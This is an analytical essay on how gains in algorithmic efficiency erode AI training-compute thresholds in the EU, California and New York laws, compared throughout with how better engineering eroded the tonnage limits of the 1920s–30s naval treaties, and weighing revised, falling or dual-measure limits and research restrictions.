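The average depends heavily on the score level of 45, where Scher's line falls about 30,000-fold a year, based on six models released within seven months. Without that level, the weighted average would be about 25-fold. A critic argued in the comments that two models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, had used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability, which made their successors look efficient. Scher removed both and still got an average of 44-fold and a median of 16-fold, and the critic conceded the point.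 Scher's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

A trend fitted to only a few models can be badly wrong when their release dates are close together. Epoch AI's article gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. If efficiency rose fivefold every month, it would rise by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

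Much of the remaining gap between 3 and 60 comes from what each estimate covers. Scher included gains from later stages of training, which Ho and colleagues left out. Scher also measured catch-up, which is how quickly developers can match an existing model's abilities with less compute. Progress on abilities that no model yet has may be slower, because developers who are catching up know the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's outputs. For a regulator who wants models with a known dangerous ability to stay above a compute limit, catch-up is the more relevant rate.

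All these estimates could be too high. Developers tune models to do well on popular tests, so scores can rise faster than useful ability. The 2024 statistical model also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction. Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

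*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for slow erosion. It uses about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score developers could expect from a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six tests, curves fitted to earlier models still held for later ones, with an error below 2 per cent. The best attainable score kept rising steadily only in mathematics. These results are hard to reconcile with even a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. The discrepancy may arise partly because Zhang and colleagues drew their curves near the top of a large group of models, while Scher followed a few record-setting ones.

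### Bigger training runs gain more

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without each new method and compared the results. The Royal Navy made roughly the same kind of comparison with the minesweepers Seagull and Leda.

The largest change tested was the move, starting in 2017, from a design called the LSTM to one called the Transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time, while a Transformer can compare all the tokens in a passage at once. A modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so the gain grew with the size of the training run. Extrapolating to the much larger runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold reduction in compute for the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers.

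Developers also learned to better balance the number of parameters against the amount of training text, which contributes a further factor of 3.7 at that scale. Everything else Gundlach and colleagues counted contributes only a factor of 2.6. The total gain from 2012 to 2023 is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the two big changes account for 88 per cent of it when counted in doublings. At 10^16 FLOP, a tiny run by current standards, the total gain could be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over the same period.

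The large-scale figures are extrapolations. The experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP, about 10,000 times less compute than the runs of 2023, so a small error in the slope would change the totals a lot. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better data or the later stages of training.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* comes closer to testing the effect of a fixed ceiling on compute. Patel and Han (2026) trained models using public designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, and capped each run at 10^19 FLOP. The 2025 combination was about 15 times as efficient as the 2019 one, a gain of 1.57 times a year. Better data alone raised efficiency 12-fold, and better model designs alone raised it 3.7-fold. They expect this rate to understate progress at leading developers, because they used small runs, easy tests and only public methods, and left out text written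 by other models.

The gains from separate improvements to AI algorithms overlap, as the weight savings in a ship's hull did. Multiplying Patel and Han's two figures would give a 44-fold gain instead of the 15-fold gain they measured. In Gundlach and colleagues' small models, multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold instead of 7.9-fold. An estimate that multiplies published gains together will therefore be too high.

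Tadepalli (2026) gives the newest estimate, about 2.5-fold a year, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, having pooled four earlier estimates in October 2026. Half the weight went to an estimate of the compute needed to run a model rather than train it, so the result is only a rough check on the others.

### Two developers, the same compute

Developers vary widely around the average rate. Mertens and colleagues separated gains shared by all developers from gains specific to particular companies or models. Shared progress made compute 7.5 times as effective between the first part of their sample, centred on early 2023, and the last part, centred on late 2024. The midpoints are about 19 months apart, so the shared gain was roughly 3.5-fold a year.

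Some developers used compute far more efficiently than others, mostly with smaller models. Microsoft was the most efficient, at 60.5 times the level of small developers, while DeepSeek was at only 2.3 times. Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained partly on text generated by other models, may explain much of its lead. Even within one company and period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th.

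The compute needed for modest abilities fell steeply. A model first scored 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for guessing, in January 2023. By the end of the sample, about two years later, major developers could reach that score with a fiftieth of the original compute. With small developers included, the requirement fell close to 8,000-fold. Compute requirements therefore fell by a factor of 6 or 7 a year for the major developers and 60 to 90 a year for the whole field. This makes Scher's headline figure plausible for abilities well behind those of the leading models, but much less plausible for the most advanced abilities.

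### Ability that adds little to the count

Distillation is one reason for these steep falls. A developer trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a large one, the teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with 3 per cent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's article. But developers usually count only the compute used to train the student. Distillation lets followers catch up with much less compute, but only after someone has trained the teacher.

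Post-training covers everything a developer does to a model after pre-training, such as teaching it to follow instructions or rewarding it for correct solutions. A single new post-training method usually improved a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would have, according to a 2023 estimate that Ho quotes. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, by putting more effort into post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 still did better than GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, including doctoral-level science questions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

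Developers can also let a model compute for longer when it answers. Reasoning models work through a problem in many written steps before they reply. On some tests, the early ones did as well as ordinary models with about ten times the training compute, though they used more compute per answer.

Training compute leaves out the computing a model does when it answers, much as standard displacement left out fuel. But extra fuel added only range, while more computing at that stage adds to the ability that the limit is meant to control. Barnett therefore warns that governments might have to monitor the running of models as well as their training, although if dangerous uses need a great deal of computing, they may be possible only in large data centres that inspectors already watch.

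### In the same units as the ton

The table compares the estimates for training compute with the naval one. The last column gives the time each measure would take to erode as much as the treaty ton did in ten years, when the fighting power of a ton rose by 19 per cent.

| Measure | Growth in worth per year | Doubling time | Time to gain 19% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty ton, middle case | 1.018 times | 40 years | 10 years |
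| Treaty ton, high case | 1.028 times | 25 years | 6 years |
| Compute, tiny runs (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.31 times | 2.5 years | 8 months |
| Compute, small runs (Patel and Han) | 1.57 times | 18 months | 5 months |
| Compute, large runs (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.1 times | 11 months | 3 months |
| Compute, 2012–23 (Ho and colleagues) | 2.8 times | 8 months | 2 months |
| Compute, shared gains (Mertens and colleagues) | 3.5 times | 7 months | 7 weeks |
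| Compute, Ho's best guess (Epoch AI) | 10 times | 3.6 months | 4 weeks |
| Compute, catch-up median (MIRI) | 16 times | 3 months | 3 weeks |
| Compute, catch-up average (MIRI) | 57 times | 2 months | 2 weeks |

For a limit on large training runs, a reasonable central estimate is that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year. That is probably too low for estimating how fast developers can catch up, once post-training and distillation are included. None of these yearly rates is based on models released in 2026.

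Doubling compute matters less than doubling tonnage. A ship of twice the size is a different kind of warship, while by Mertens and colleagues' formula doubling a model's compute raises its score from 50 per cent to about 56. One way to allow for this is to compare each rate of progress with the whole range of sizes. A 35,000-ton battleship is about 4.5 doublings larger than a 1,500-ton destroyer. At the naval rate, weight savings would have taken some 180 years to match that difference, if engineers could have sustained the rate. Models at the 95th percentile of the sample used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th, or a little over ten doublings. At Ho and colleagues' rate, better algorithms match that difference in about seven years. Even on this scale, compute loses its value as a measure roughly 25 times as fast as tonnage did.

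The treaties also kept ships from getting bigger, while the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More and more models therefore exceed any fixed limit on training compute, even as abilities that once required more compute than the limit become possible below it.

### Where the likeness fails

Switching from LSTMs to Transformers is a gain a developer can make only once, like a shipyard's switch from rivets to welds. AI is therefore more like shipbuilding than a smooth yearly rate of progress suggests. But the gain from the Transformer kept growing as developers trained larger models, while the gain from welding stayed the same. Ships also had a physical limit, since even weightless machinery would not have doubled the fighting power of a treaty ton. None of the estimates for AI includes such a limit.

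Efficiency gains in AI may also speed up later gains, because AI systems now do some of the research that produces them, whereas a better cruiser did not help to design the next one. Tadepalli simulated this feedback with hardware and human staff held fixed, and progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of the runs. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability, because the inputs are so uncertain. The most important input was the rate of efficiency progress.

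A strict cap on compute might slow the erosion. If most gains appear only in larger runs, developers held to a fixed size would not benefit from them and might not even discover them, as Gundlach and colleagues point out. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the biggest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because their runs were growing. Under a lasting limit, they might look for methods that suit small runs, as navies turned to welding and light alloys once they could not build bigger ships. Patel and Han's figure of 1.57 times a year suggests that progress would continue under a cap, though their runs were far smaller than any limit now in law.

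New methods also spread slowly through a fleet, because navies replaced only a few ships each year and a major refit kept a ship in the dockyard for a long time. This delay helped the treaties' fleet totals remain a useful measure of fighting power. AI has little of that delay, because a developer can post-train an existing model without repeating the pre-training and then copy the improved version to every data centre it uses.

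AI training methods are also harder for outsiders to see than warship-building methods were. British constructors presented papers on welding to their professional institution, and foreign journalists described the Deutschland's welded hull while the ship was still being built. Some AI research is just as open, such as the NanoGPT speedrun described in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, in which contributors compete to train a small model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. But leading companies keep many of their best methods secret, and Ansari notes that regulators still rely on developers' own figures for compute.

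Navies could declare false figures too, as Germany did for the cruiser Admiral Hipper. But a foreign navy that learned a cruiser's true weight knew fairly well what its builders could have fitted into it. Even an accurate compute figure for an AI model leaves a wide range of possible ability. The 41-fold spread between models from the same developer and period is equivalent to more than three years of algorithmic progress at a rate of 3 times a year.

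## What can an agreement do when its unit of measure loses meaning?

An agreement can revise its limit, add a second measure, lower the limit every year, or restrict the research that erodes the measure. The naval powers used only the first two. They changed several limits at later conferences, though never to account for lighter hulls and engines. They also limited the bore of guns as well as the weight of ships. AI laws also rely on the first two options, but so far no government seems to have changed a compute threshold because algorithms improved.

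Lowering a compute limit would offset better algorithms, but only until a few unmonitored chips are enough to train a dangerous model. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today could be trained on that few chips in about six years. Restricting research would slow the improvement in algorithms, but governments would find the restrictions very hard to enforce.

### The conference planned for 1931

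The negotiators at Washington expected technology to change. Article XXI of their treaty required the United States to call a conference of all five powers "in view of possible technical and scientific developments" (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922, in *Foreign Relations of the United States*). The conference was to meet as soon as possible after the treaty had been in force for eight years. Since the treaty took effect on 17 August 1923, that meant after August 1931.

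The conference apparently never met under that name, because the powers had already revised the treaty in London in 1930. The text reproduced by NavWeaps shows that they put off building replacement battleships until after 1936. They also extended the definition of an aircraft carrier to cover carriers of any size. The Washington definition had covered only those above 10,000 tons, so smaller ones escaped the limit on total carrier tonnage, and Japan had laid down such a ship, Ryujo, in November 1929.

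That revision closed a gap a shipbuilder had found. But the cruiser limit stayed at 10,000 tons and the definition of standard displacement did not change, although American yards had already saved weight in Pensacola with welding and aluminium. By the middle estimate of 1.8 per cent a year, the powers would have had to cut the cruiser limit to about 8,800 tons to keep a new ship's fighting power at its 1923 level.

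Article XXI also let any power ask for a conference if changed circumstances affected its naval security. But amendments needed "mutual agreement", so any of the five powers could block an amendment. A navy that was ahead in saving weight had little reason to accept a lower limit.

The powers held the last review because Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, which obliged them to meet within a year. The US State Department's *London Naval Conference, 1935* dates the meeting from 9 December 1935 to 26 March 1936. In October 1935 *Naval Limitation*, a New Zealand newspaper report, described hopes that the powers could still agree on limits for individual ships if they failed to agree on fleet totals. The conference did roughly that, keeping limits on individual ships but losing the fleet totals, which new technology had eroded more slowly than the individual limits.

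The 1936 treaty's own review clause required Britain to start consultations in late 1940 for a conference in 1941, but by then Britain was at war, and the conference never met.

### Who can change a compute threshold?

The European Union can revise its threshold more easily than the naval powers could revise theirs. The EU AI Act's *Article 51* (2024) requires the European Commission to amend the figure of 10^25 FLOP "when necessary", and gives "algorithmic improvements" as one possible reason. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. But as Ansari points out, the Act has no formula for adjusting the number.

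In February 2026 the Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold dated from 2023, and tens of models were about to pass it. It apparently still stands at 10^25.

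| Rule | Threshold | Who can change it | Changes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The Commission, by delegated act | Apparently none |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | The state legislature, after yearly advice | None; first advice due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | The state legislature | Dropped two other tests in March 2026, kept 10^26 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 for most models | The president | Revoked in January 2025 |

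California's law leaves the legislature to decide whether to update the definition of a "frontier model", meaning one of the most advanced AI models. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the state's Department of Technology must make a recommendation every year, considering whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can check. The California Assembly's committee analysis, *SB 1047*, describes amendments to an earlier bill that would have let a state agency change the definition itself from 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

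Federal rules could also change what the states require. Illinois now has a frontier AI law too. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes that all three states let developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards. California's department must align its advice with any federal definition, as far as the state law's purposes allow.

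### Raise it or lower it?

Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, but the EU has faced pressure to raise its own. Ansari cites a proposal to set it at 10^26 and review it periodically. The two positions differ because a regulator who wants to cover only the most advanced models must raise the threshold as training runs grow, while one who wants to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability must lower it as algorithms improve.

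The table starts both regulators at 10^25 FLOP in 2023. It assumes that the largest training runs grow fivefold a year and that algorithms become three times as efficient.

| Year | To cover only the largest runs | To cover the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 2024 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2025 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

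After three years the two numbers differ by a factor of more than 3,000, so no single threshold can do both jobs for long.

California chose the first job. Its review clause calls for a definition that keeps to models "at the frontier", so following it would probably mean raising the number. That would leave out models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that such models might pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state might then need another law.

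### A second measure

The naval treaties limited guns as well as tonnage. Besides capping calibre, the Washington treaty allowed a carrier at most ten guns above 6 inches, or eight if the ship exceeded 27,000 tons. A navy rebuilding an old battleship could not change its side armour or the calibre, number or general type of mounting of its main guns, with exceptions for France, Italy and one British ship. So a navy that saved 1,500 tons by fitting new engines to an old battleship could not use the weight for a thicker belt or bigger main guns.

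Calibre was a more stable measure than tonnage, because better engineering could not make an 8-inch gun count as a smaller one. But a heavier shell could still improve the gun, as could a mounting that let it point higher and shoot further. In the 1920s Britain objected when the United States planned to raise the elevation of the guns on its older battleships.

Navies also shifted their effort to ships that the treaty limited less. In *Five Arms Control Lessons*, Costlow (2022) argues that limits on battleships moved the competition to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Costlow quotes the naval historian Stephen Roskill, who judged that the conference ensured a large increase in the size and armament of one important class. Costlow goes too far in calling the new cruisers unconstrained, since the treaty limited the size and guns of each one, although it did not limit how many a navy could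 build until 1930.

A second measure helps if exceeding either limit is enough to bring a ship under the rule. The Washington treaty counted a ship as a capital ship if it exceeded 10,000 tons *or* carried a gun above 8 inches. A ship with 11-inch guns would therefore have counted even if its builders had kept it under 10,000 tons, but it would have fallen outside a definition that required both conditions.

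According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's original RAISE Act covered models that both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, as well as models distilled from them. The cost test narrowed the law, and would have narrowed it further as computing got cheaper. The distillation test protected the law against a known way of getting ability with less compute. In March 2026, nine months before the law was to take effect, the state dropped both tests.

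The amended law does count operations from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as California's does, so a developer can cross the threshold after pre-training has finished. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article that defends thresholds, notes that the EU also counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data. A developer who trains a small model on a large model's outputs would have to count the computing used to produce those outputs, though apparently not the computing used to train the large model. Wider counting helps a threshold capture some of the capability gained through post-training and distillation, but it can't correct for better model designs, which need fewer operations to reach the same capability.

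Both states place their heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. That spares small companies, but it also exempts the followers who gain most from cheaper training.

The EU uses a second measure in the more protective way, by letting the Commission place a model under the stricter rules even if it took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, based on criteria such as test results and number of users. However, the Commission has not made this route a priority and, according to LexisNexis, moved the systemic-risk criteria down its list for 2026. The EU also combines compute with ability at a lower level. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the basic rules cover a model that took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. The research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models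 of that size.

Tests of what a model can do have two drawbacks as a replacement for counts of its inputs, though they would seem to be a better measure. A developer can run them only after training at least part of the model, while California's review clause gives preference to definitions that a developer can apply beforehand. Barnett adds that test scores are hard to translate into a level of risk. Regulators can use compute to decide which models to test and the test results to decide what to do about them, but this leaves out capable models that efficiency gains let developers train with less compute, unless another rule covers them.

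### A limit that falls every year

No naval treaty lowered the tonnage limit for individual ships year by year. The nearest thing was a timetable for scrapping old battleships. Under the Washington treaty, the total tonnage of Britain's capital ships was to fall from 580,450 to 558,950 once two new ships were complete, and eventually to 525,000. These cuts brought Britain level with the United States and were unrelated to better engineering.

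The powers lowered some limits when they negotiated again in 1936. The last column below shows the limit that would have kept a new ship's fighting power at its 1922 level, using the middle estimate of a 28 per cent gain per ton.

| Type of ship | Limit in 1922 (tons) | Limit in 1936 (tons) | Limit for constant fighting power (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruiser | 10,000 | 8,000 | 7,800 |
| Aircraft carrier | 27,000 | 23,000 | 21,100 |
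| Capital ship | 35,000 | 35,000 | 27,300 |

The match for cruisers is close but probably a coincidence, because Britain had long wanted smaller, cheaper ones. Still, it shows that one ordinary renegotiation could have offset fourteen years of naval engineering. In 1938, however, Britain, the United States and France raised the battleship limit to 45,000 tons because they suspected Japan of building larger ships.

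AI advances fast enough that a regulator would need to act every year. A draft treaty from advocates of a global compute cap would start by banning systems above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and regulating those above 10^21. Its members would review the ban at least once a year, because dangerous systems will need less compute over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) describes a similar regime. Governments would ban training above a threshold, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and lower the threshold if dangerous models become possible beneath it. Neither plan specifies how fast the threshold should fall.

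Estimates of algorithmic progress disagree so much that a fixed rate could easily be wrong. Suppose a cap of 10^25 falls threefold a year. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, then after three years the cap is 37 times too high to block the ability it was meant to prevent. If efficiency grows only 1.57-fold a year, the cap is seven times too low and bans many harmless models. Complying would also get harder every year. After four years the cap would be 1.2 × 10^23, less than half the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

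Barnett worries more that the threshold could fall too low to enforce. Governments can find a data centre with 100,000 chips, but not every office with eight. One H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second, so eight of them, kept 40 per cent busy for a year, would perform about 10^23. The table gives rough estimates of how long algorithmic progress would take to bring a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today within reach of such a machine.

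| Efficiency gain per year | Until eight chips suffice | Until one chip suffices |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times | 15 years | 20 years |
| 3 times | 6 years | 8 years |
| 10 times | 3 years | 4 years |
| 60 times | Under 2 years | About 2 years |

These times could be too short, because many past gains were much smaller in small training runs, and eight chips may lack the memory for a large model. They could also be too long, because chips are improving and developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites, which would let them pool clusters that are each too small to monitor. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their maximum size, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that multi-site training produces. Each of these steps means inspecting more people who are doing nothing dangerous.

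### Would a compute cap slow research or encourage it?

Finding better algorithms also takes compute, so a strict enough cap on compute might slow its erosion as a measure. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this on 36 pre-training improvements used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. Barnett estimated how many operations the original experiments took and how powerful the hardware was, then counted how many of the improvements would have fitted under various caps.

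About half of the 36 improvements would still have been possible under even very strict caps on researchers' computing. One cap limited researchers to the number of operations used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, and another limited them to eight H100s. Nine of the improvements needed almost no operations, because they made the same calculation run more efficiently and researchers could prove this without training a model.

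Half the improvements could also account for much more than half the progress, since Barnett counted each one equally. The Transformer, which brought some of the largest gains, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single eight-chip machine. That machine had about 1 per cent of the computing power that the eight-H100 cap would have allowed.

The estimates have errors in both directions. Barnett used published experiments, which leave out failed attempts and many later tests on larger models, so developing an improvement probably took more compute than estimated. But researchers with less compute could have run smaller experiments and stopped the bad ones sooner. The study also covers only pre-training and only methods that developers made public. Among improvements that needed more than negligible compute, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median such improvement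 will take 10^24 operations by 2028, and a cap near that level might start to slow research.

The effect of a cap also depends on what it limits. Barnett's caps limited all the compute a researcher could use, but most proposals limit only the compute that goes into a single model, which leaves the chips free for other work. If a developer's chips could perform 10^27 operations in a year, but only 10^25 could go into any one model, the developer could use the rest to repeat the Transformer experiments more than 20 million times.

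Such a developer would have good reason to look for efficiency, because under a cap it could not buy more compute even when that would be cheaper than finding a better method. The same pressure led navies to adopt welding sooner. Barnett thinks strict caps could plausibly turn researchers towards methods that need less compute to develop and that work best in small models. Those methods would weaken the cap the most.

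DeepSeek offers a small piece of evidence. American export controls have restricted its access to the best chips, and it developed 5 of the 17 improvements that Barnett lists for its V3 model. But Barnett warns that companies tend to cite their own work, and DeepSeek might have been as inventive with more chips.

The naval treaties also left engineers with fewer ships to learn from, and a compute cap would likewise leave researchers without large training runs to test their methods. This loss could outweigh the added incentive to save compute, especially for methods whose benefits appear only in large models. On balance, a cap on single models would probably slow progress at the most advanced level but do little to stop developers from reaching existing abilities with less compute.

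### Restricting the research

The naval treaties did not restrict welding, steelmaking or boiler design. A ban would have made little sense, because merchant shipyards and power stations used the same methods, and an inspector could not have told research for a cruiser from research for a cargo ship.

Barnett argues that AI needs such restrictions if governments want to hold back development for more than a few months. The restrictions would cover work on making AI more capable in general and on spreading training across many sites, but not narrow and safe uses. Governments could track the leading researchers and interview them regularly. Barnett thinks this might be feasible because few people can advance the most capable models, and a government that recruited them for a secret programme would have trouble hiding their absence.

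The plan has serious weaknesses, several of which Barnett points out. Researchers could move to a country that refuses to take part. States might not let foreign inspectors into classified programmes, even those that did no forbidden research. Watching people would be much less useful if AI systems could do the research themselves. The 2025 study adds another difficulty, since a valuable experiment may need only a few chips and would be hard to notice. Restrictions would also delay useful work, because a method that makes a dangerous model cheaper usually makes a medical or scientific one cheaper too.

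Still, this is the only remedy that would slow the erosion itself. Barnett classifies continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a published method. A government would therefore have to start using this remedy early, before it could be sure the danger justified it.

### Are compute thresholds worth keeping?

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends that regulators use a threshold only as a first filter to trigger closer scrutiny, and that they update it. The article acknowledges that training compute does not track every risk and that better algorithms can make it a weaker measure. But developers can estimate compute before they train a model, and regulators can check it afterwards. A threshold also spares universities and small companies, because large runs cost so much.

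On this view, a filter can remain useful even after its measure has eroded a good deal. If a harmless model falls above the line, its developer has to write some reports and run some tests. Another developer may reach the same ability with a model below the line a year or two later, but by then the leading developer's safety work may have helped others understand the risks and prepare defences.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that rival states can verify compute, because a large training run leaves evidence before the model is finished. Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare every run above a set size. The declarations would warn each side of what the other was doing, without requiring either to stop.

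Critics reply that a compute threshold may not separate dangerous models from safe ones even when a government first sets it. Ansari finds three doubtful assumptions behind the EU threshold: that regulators can get reliable figures for compute, that 10^25 FLOP divides high risk from low, and that it will continue to do so. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread in efficiency within single companies, which gives reason to doubt the second assumption. At that spread, an efficient model trained with 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP could match an inefficient one trained with 10^26, but only the inefficient one would fall under the laws of California or New York.

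The first doubt is about honesty as well as measurement, because regulators rely on the compute figures that developers report. The Washington treaty required each power to tell the others the length, beam and draught of every new capital ship and carrier, as well as its tonnage. A rival could multiply the three dimensions, allow for the shape of the hull and check whether the declared tonnage was plausible. A government could falsify the dimensions too, but its figures had to agree with one another and with what foreign observers could see. Current AI laws have no comparable check on declared compute.

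Critics can also point out that a developer can make a model more capable without new training, by letting it compute for longer when it answers. Daley accepts this and concludes that compute is a defensible measure for now but cannot be a permanent one.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the defenders mostly have reporting rules in mind and the strongest objections apply to bans. A government can still learn much from a reporting rule that misses some models, but a ban that misses them fails at its main purpose. The defenders therefore have the better case for the laws now in force, provided regulators revise them, but the critics have the better case against relying on a fixed cap for many years.

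Even with a good review process, someone must decide when the measure has become obsolete, and Daley expects that decision to be political. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither side derived its number from seismology, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise treat every new training method as proof that the threshold no longer works, while supporters could play down the problem when the threshold really had lost meaning.

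Daley suggests that rival states test monitoring methods together before they negotiate, as an international group of seismologists did over two decades for the later nuclear test ban. In two decades, the middle naval rate would have raised the fighting power of a treaty ton by about 40 per cent. AI developers whose efficiency triples every year would make the same gain in about four months, so Daley wants the joint tests to run in short cycles that the parties can revise.
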